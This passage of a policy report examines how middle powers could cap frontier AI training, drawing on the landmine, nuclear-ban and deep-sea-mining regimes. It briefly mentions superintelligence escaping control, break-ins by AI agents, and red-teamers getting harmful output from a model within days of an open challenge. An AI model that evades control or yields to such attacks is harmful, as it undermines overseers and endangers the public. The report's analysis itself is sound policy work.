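A heavy exit penalty would also require the other members to punish the Netherlands if it left, even though Dutch chipmaking machines had given them much of their leverage. The penalty might deter Japan from joining, since a government that fears American pressure will want to be able to leave.

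Timing is a more serious problem because, as the drafters admit, even full isolation might not stop a superpower that thinks it is close to superintelligence. Suppose isolation cost the United States 5% of its GDP for three years, or about $4.4 trillion at its 2024 size. A president who expected superintelligence within those three years might think that a reasonable price. The Second World War cost the country 40% of GDP in its peak year.

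The drafters think harsh economic measures could still slow a superpower's programme and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. Elsewhere, however, they expect superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. The coalition's leverage over chips is therefore likely to shrink as the danger grows, and each use of it gives the target another reason to find a substitute.

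### France and the Netherlands promote an AI industry

Governments that want AI to be safer may also want to lead in it. France and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call in November. On 2 December President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, met European leaders and eight large companies in Paris to promote European AI. The companies (Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) promised to work on joint projects.

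Macron said that Europe could win the race and wanted to, according to Enikos. His office estimated that the companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to the European economy between 2030 and 2035. He also said that France had reserved 25 gigawatts of electricity for data centres, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025. The same day, his office, the Élysée, published the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026) and announced EFAI, a public-private programme for European AI research.

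The two Paris calls are compatible because the November text set no limit on what companies may build. A country can test its models carefully and still try to make better ones. But a treaty that capped training would force France to choose between them, because the cap would apply to Mistral too.

The Netherlands would face a similar choice through ASML, which gives the coalition its best leverage. ASML earns money by selling the machines used to make frontier AI chips. It also became the largest shareholder in Mistral, a developer that a cap could restrict, after investing €1.3 billion in 2025.

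### Restrain, build or ally

Advisers to middle powers disagree about how these countries should use their influence. Miotti wants them to help prohibit superintelligence. The best argument for this is that a country gains little from being close to the winner if nobody can control what the winner builds. He also argues in *Persuasion* that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller chips could make superintelligence so cheap to build that it can't be monitored. Middle powers would then lose their influence over the supply chain, so they have a reason to use it soon.

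William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, also wants middle powers to lead, but in *The Future of Multilateralism* (2026) he argues that states should consider agreements on military technology only if they include tough inspections. Otherwise, honest members restrain themselves while their rivals cheat. A coalition without the United States and China could inspect its own members, but not the data centres it was most worried about.

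Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wants middle powers to build frontier models together. In a podcast that Tom Reed posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he estimated that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is about 0.7% a year of the combined GDP of the 20 countries that first signed the September call. Leicht fears that countries without frontier AI will have no economic leverage if a dominant power demands a military base or part of their territory. The June order against Anthropic strengthens his argument, because a country with its own model would have kept that model.

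Under Leicht's plan, these countries would still depend on American suppliers at first, since they would probably have to train on Nvidia's chips. The plan would also add another competitor to the race. If the danger is that any superintelligence would escape control, one built by allied democracies would be no safer. But if the main danger is domination by the United States or China, the plan addresses it more directly than a cap that neither country accepts.

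An essay published by Forethought, a research group, recommends that middle powers help the United States in return for continued access to frontier AI and military technology. The best argument for such an alliance is that Washington might plausibly agree to it. It would also preserve the security guarantees that a confrontation would endanger. To hold the United States to the deal, middle powers would have to be ready to turn to China and stop sending chips to America if Washington refused them access. As a fallback, the essay proposes binding the United States so that it cannot use its dominance to crush its partners.

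Britain might be able to make that threat credible, but Taiwan could not, and Japan would find it very hard. An alliance would also not slow the race. If middle powers sent more chips and money to the United States, they might bring superintelligence closer in exchange for a promise that a later president could break.

Another article, *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, advises middle powers to develop safety rules with Silicon Valley companies, roughly as the Paris Call does. This approach avoids a fight with Washington, but the companies can refuse any rule that would stop their next model.

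A government can combine parts of this advice by investing in its own models, keeping its alliance with the United States and still supporting a future cap. It would find it harder to use the same leverage for every purpose. For example, if the Netherlands threatened to withhold chipmaking machines unless American developers stopped training, it could not also offer those machines as its contribution to an alliance.

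Middle powers could start by demanding only information. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, explains that a state that controls an essential link can use it to collect information as well as to deny access. The Netherlands and Japan could make export licences for chip equipment conditional on reports of how many advanced AI chips each factory makes and who buys them. American chipmakers and TSMC would lose some secrecy but could still buy the equipment. Washington might still object, but it would have less reason to start a trade war over a reporting requirement than over an embargo. The reports would give the coalition much of the chip register that inspectors would need to enforce a cap.

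## Judging whether the coalition works, and keeping its members

With a register of chips, a coalition would know where the world's AI compute is. Its members would also need to know whether their treaty makes anyone safer, which they cannot judge from the number of signatories. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the nuclear weapons ban, but nine years later no government is known to have dismantled a warhead because of it.

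### Five measures of success

| Measure | What it tells a coalition | Evidence needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | How many governments support the aim | The official list of signatories | A signature commits a government to little |
| Ratifications | How many states the treaty binds | The official list of parties, and new national laws | A state with nothing to give up counts as much as one with a large industry |
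| Compliance | Whether members keep their promises | Inspections, records of stocks, whistleblowers | Members' own reports can leave out violations |
| Holdouts' conduct | Whether outsiders have changed | Their production, trade and use before and after the treaty | They may have changed for other reasons |
| Harm | Whether fewer people suffer | Counts over many years, and an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty | Wars or better reporting can move the numbers |

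If 60 states ratified a cap on AI training and obeyed it while OpenAI trained its next model as planned, the coalition would do well on the first three measures but not on the last two. If the United States and China quietly stopped their largest runs without signing anything, the first three measures would not reflect the change.

Harm is the hardest of the five to measure for AI. A coalition can count break-ins by AI agents, but once companies have to report them, the count will probably rise even if agents behave better. Nobody can count catastrophes that a cap prevented. The nearest substitute is the number and size of training runs above the cap, inside or outside the coalition.

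### What the landmine treaty changed

The landmine treaty has succeeded most clearly in getting its members to destroy their own mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) summarises the latest Landmine Monitor, a yearly report from a campaign the group co-founded. Ninety-four countries have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, and 157 of the 162 members say they have none left. Thirty-two members have cleared all the minefields they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Greece and Ukraine still have stocks that the treaty required them to destroy.

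More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. Fifteen states outside the Mine Ban Treaty now make them or keep the option to do so, and India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing or developing them. Open trade between governments had almost stopped by the late 1990s. The treaty does not explain all of this decline, because the United States had suspended its exports in 1992. The main recent exception is the United States' supply of mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025).

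The casualty record is less encouraging. Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, then rose to 17 a day in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The total for 2025 was 6,929, 10% more than the year before, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). These figures also include casualties from other explosives left over from war.

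The stockpile figures are better evidence of what the treaty did than the casualty figures, which depend heavily on where wars break out. Half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. Syria's casualties rose by more than half because people returned to mined land after the Assad government fell, as the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) explains. Members can also have casualties for decades after they stop laying mines. Afghanistan, for example, had almost 500. The 55 million destroyed mines can no longer hurt anyone, though nobody knows how many people they would have hurt.

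US policy on anti-personnel mines has changed from president to president. Barack Obama's administration limited use of the mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014. Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in 2022, and Trump's second administration reversed US limits again in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

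For years the United States also helped pay to clear other countries' minefields, although it never joined the treaty. In 2025 it froze this funding, which delayed some clearance programmes and ended others, according to APP's *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025). A coalition can benefit from help given by a state outside the treaty, but has no right to demand that it continue.

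### Five members leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the withdrawals, the first in its history, took effect between late December 2025 and 20 February 2026.

The number of members understates the loss to the mine ban treaty. It had 166 parties in December 2025 and has 162 now, because five states left and Lebanon joined. But Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028. Together that is more than a quarter of the number that countries have destroyed under the treaty. Polish officials have also suggested exporting mines to allies, which could revive the trade.

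All five countries are on or near Russia's border, and they cited regional security. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively since invading Ukraine in 2022. A holdout's conduct therefore drove members out, whereas the treaty's supporters had hoped that members would influence holdouts by example.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it instead announced that it would "suspend" the treaty during its war with Russia. Several members formally objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. The withdrawal rule kept Ukraine formally bound, but the country has made and used new mines since the announcement.

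Three of the five countries that left (Estonia, Finland and Latvia) signed the September call for control of frontier AI, which Finland leads. They may sincerely want limits on AI, but they might still leave an AI treaty if they thought that Russia, or a country helping it, was gaining a military advantage from larger models.

### The nuclear ban after nine years

The nuclear ban treaty is still growing, but slowly. It had 69 parties in November 2023 (United Nations, *Second Meeting of State Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2023) and 73 in February 2025 (United Nations, *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). It now has 75, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. Many of the 122 governments that voted for the text are therefore still not bound by it.

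None of the members has nuclear weapons, so their compliance is easy and is little evidence that the treaty is strong. The nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the treaty's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The members agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations willing to help, but they put off creating a trust fund, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. They also asked nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as they add AI to their command systems.

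Melissa Parke, of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had expanded its compensation law for test victims during the conference. The timing makes some influence possible, but both governments were also responding to their own citizens, and neither gave up any nuclear weapons.

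The world had about 15,000 nuclear warheads in 2017 and has more than 12,000 today. The fall came mostly from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired, not from the nuclear weapons ban treaty. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that arsenals are expected to grow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

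There is better evidence of an effect on investors. In 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, partly because of the new treaty, although the Netherlands had voted against it. Campaigners counted about 340 financial institutions with money in such companies in 2021 and about 260 in 2024. But the companies can still raise money, because governments pay them reliably and the remaining investors hold hundreds of billions of dollars in their shares and bonds.

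AI developers might be more exposed to this kind of pressure, since they need enormous sums from private investors to build data centres. But a pension fund that sold its AI shares would give up an investment that many people expect to grow quickly, and other investors would probably buy the shares.

### The moratorium on deep-sea mining

The campaign against deep-sea mining is closer to the AI case in one respect, because its supporters want to stop an industry before it starts. Companies hope to mine the Pacific floor for nodules, which are lumps of rock that contain cobalt, nickel, copper and manganese. In international waters, the right to license this work belongs to the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which was created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States has not ratified that convention.

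Palau, Fiji and Samoa launched an alliance for a moratorium on deep-sea mining on 27 June 2022 (Greenpeace, *Palau Fiji and Samoa launch alliance against deep sea mining*, 2022). Fiji had already adopted its own moratorium in 2019 (Fijian Government, *Fiji Supports Moratorium on Deep Sea Mining*, 2022). Kenya became the 42nd supporter in June 2026 (KBC, *Ocean conference*). A few months later, Alberts and Alegría put the number at 46, compared with 171 countries in the International Seabed Authority (*US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*).

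These governments have taken a position but not signed a treaty, so there are no ratifications to count. They may have helped delay mining. The ISA's annual session ended in summer 2026 without agreement on rules for commercial extraction, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). But ISA members also disagree about how to share the profits and who should pay for damage, as A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) points out, so the rules might be late even without the campaign.

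While the moratorium gained supporters, the United States moved toward mining. It regards mining the international seabed as every country's freedom. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, changed its rules to let companies apply to explore and mine in a single filing. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, submitted such an application the next day, covering 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

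The United States has not yet permitted anyone to mine in international waters. By the end of September, NOAA had certified one application to explore, and conservation groups had sued over it, according to a press release from one of the plaintiffs, the Center for Biological Diversity (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The agency expected to decide on the larger application by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). A favourable decision would only move that application to an environmental review.

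In November the US government also auctioned exploration rights to more than 31 million acres off American Samoa, according to Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). That seabed is in US waters, where the ISA has no authority.

No company has mined the deep sea commercially, so the harm is still close to zero. Companies still lack permits and The Metals Company is still developing its equipment, so the absence of mining doesn't show that the moratorium's supporters have succeeded. A better test will come if the United States grants a permit, because investors, insurers and ports would then have to decide whether to deal with a company that 46 governments want to stop.

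The Metals Company is also seeking an area from the United States that partly overlaps with areas where its subsidiaries hold ISA contracts. The ISA opened an inquiry into whether such contractors are breaking their obligations, yet in July it extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. An AI developer could likewise train its models in a country outside a treaty and keep selling to customers in member countries.

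### Do holdouts follow a norm they have not accepted?

The political scientist Adam Bower's 2017 book *Norms Without the Great Powers* examined the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court, both of which the United States, Russia and China refused to join. He found that such treaties can sometimes still change what states outside them regard as acceptable, leading those states to adjust their policies or feel obliged to defend their exceptions.

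In 1996, three other political scientists, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argued that states usually comply with treaties because most treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. By the same reasoning, a holdout government may seem to follow a norm when it has only given up something it valued little.

Looking at what a holdout does when restraint has serious drawbacks can help tell the two explanations apart. The United States used hardly any anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, but it seldom needed them. When Ukraine was losing ground in 2024, the United States sent it mines that stop working after a set time, and asked Ukraine to keep them away from populated areas. The norm seems to have influenced how the United States supplied the mines, but it did not stop the delivery.

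American ocean policy fits the sceptical account even better. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would not join the Law of the Sea convention but would respect its rules on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation. He rejected its rules on seabed mining. The United States had little to lose by following the navigation rules, which also protect its own navy.

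Frontier AI is worth far more to the United States than landmines or seabed nodules, so a coalition should not expect the country to copy a cap on training out of respect for the norm. The United States might copy a deadline for reporting AI incidents, which would impose little burden and would protect Americans too. If it did, the coalition should count that as a real gain, but not as a sign that a cap would come next.

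### How an AI agreement could decay

Members could lose interest in an AI treaty because it worked. If a cap prevented disasters for five years, a new finance minister might notice only the companies that had moved abroad. Members could also leave because they had come to fear a rival more, as some members of the treaty banning landmines did.

Suspicion of cheating can do damage even when nobody proves a violation. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 after accusing the United States of breaking it, and the two countries never agreed on a replacement. They have also accused each other of violating the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors to check such claims. A sudden improvement in a Chinese AI model could come from a new algorithm or a secret training run. Without access to the developer's records, American officials might assume it was a secret run and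 let their own companies exceed the cap.

Members could also leave if better algorithms made the treaty's FLOP threshold obsolete. Those that had given up the most would have the strongest reason to question whether their sacrifice served a purpose.

### When should a restriction end?

Most proposals for limiting AI treat the limit as temporary, but few explain how governments would know when to lift it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses this question. Finke assumed that the NATO countries and China had agreed to a cap on training compute, that a few weaker outsiders might catch up, and that members obeyed mainly to protect their reputations. He also found that none of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties he reviewed defines a point at which its purpose is complete and the whole treaty ends.

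Finke calls a test that governments agree on in advance a "relaxation condition". When the world meets the condition, the cap rises. He wanted the condition to track the real risk, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom, and have worked before. He gave the most weight to tracking the risk. The table shows his ratings of some options.

| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Main difficulty |
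|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race as soon as the cap expires |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | The record of weaker models says little about stronger ones, and someone could stage an incident |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Governments have rarely cooperated so closely |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts do not agree on how much is enough |

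Progress in safety is the most sensible condition for lifting the cap, but a test can make a system look safer than it is. Finke described a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total. No single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When an open challenge later let anyone try, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that lifted its cap after the first test would have done so too early.

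Nobody can yet write a reliable condition for raising the cap, so Finke recommended that the cap start immediately and last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The members would have to approve them. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let the agreement end.

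This plan lets governments act without waiting for a scientific consensus. Its weakness is that the cap expires after five years by default, so a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension, and wait. Finke suggested that the approval of some of the members could be enough, which would help. The treaty could also keep the cap until a large majority voted to lift it, though fewer governments would join on those terms.

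### How members should be able to leave

Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events made the treaty dangerous for it. He had in mind an outsider suddenly acquiring enough chips to match the members. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond before the outsider finished building one. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

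| Treaty | Notice a member must give | How members have used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 to build missile defences |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | 6 months, longer if the state is at war | Five countries left in 2025–26 |
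| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | The United States left, rejoined, and gave notice again |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | 12 months, longer if the state is at war | Nobody has left |

Four months' notice of withdrawal is short for a treaty between rivals. A member that already had large data centres could give notice on 1 January and start a forbidden training run on 1 May. The others would have little time to change its mind, and some would prepare runs of their own. A year's notice would leave more time for talks, but a member that feared an outsider might then break the treaty instead of waiting.

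Finke's clause would work badly for a coalition of middle powers, because the strongest developers would be outside it from the start. Any member could call the latest American model an extraordinary event and leave. The coalition would need a narrower clause, such as one that applied only if inspectors confirmed a new threat that members had not known about when they joined. It could also adapt the wartime rule in the landmine treaty, so that no state could leave while inspectors were investigating it for a violation.

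### A checklist for an AI coalition

Before their treaty takes effect, members should record figures such as the largest known training runs and the number of reported incidents, so they can compare later figures with them. The deadlines and amounts below are suggestions.

| What to check | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Governments with chip suppliers, large markets or AI developers sign | Only states with nothing to restrict sign |
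| Ratifications | Within two years, most signatories pass laws that let a regulator stop a training run | Governments praise the treaty but send no bill to parliament |
| Compliance | Inspectors find the chips that members declared, and sales records match | Chips are missing, or a member turns inspectors away |
| Holdouts' conduct | An American or Chinese developer cancels a run that it could afford and had planned | Outside developers exceed the cap on their usual schedule |
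| Harm | Serious break-ins fall while reporting stays at least as thorough | The number falls because companies have stopped reporting |
| The threshold | Officials test models just below the cap every year, and members lower it when needed | Models below the cap match those that the treaty was meant to prevent |
| Suspected cheating | Inspectors settle an accusation within weeks and publish their finding | Governments trade accusations that nobody can check |
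| Money | Members pay their contributions, and the inspectorate fills its posts | Inspectors cancel visits for lack of funds |
| Pressure from outside | Members share the losses when a frontier state punishes one of them | One member leaves in return for a trade deal, and others open talks of their own |
| The end of the cap | Members agree on conditions for raising it at least a year before it expires | Developers buy chips and reserve power for the day after it expires |
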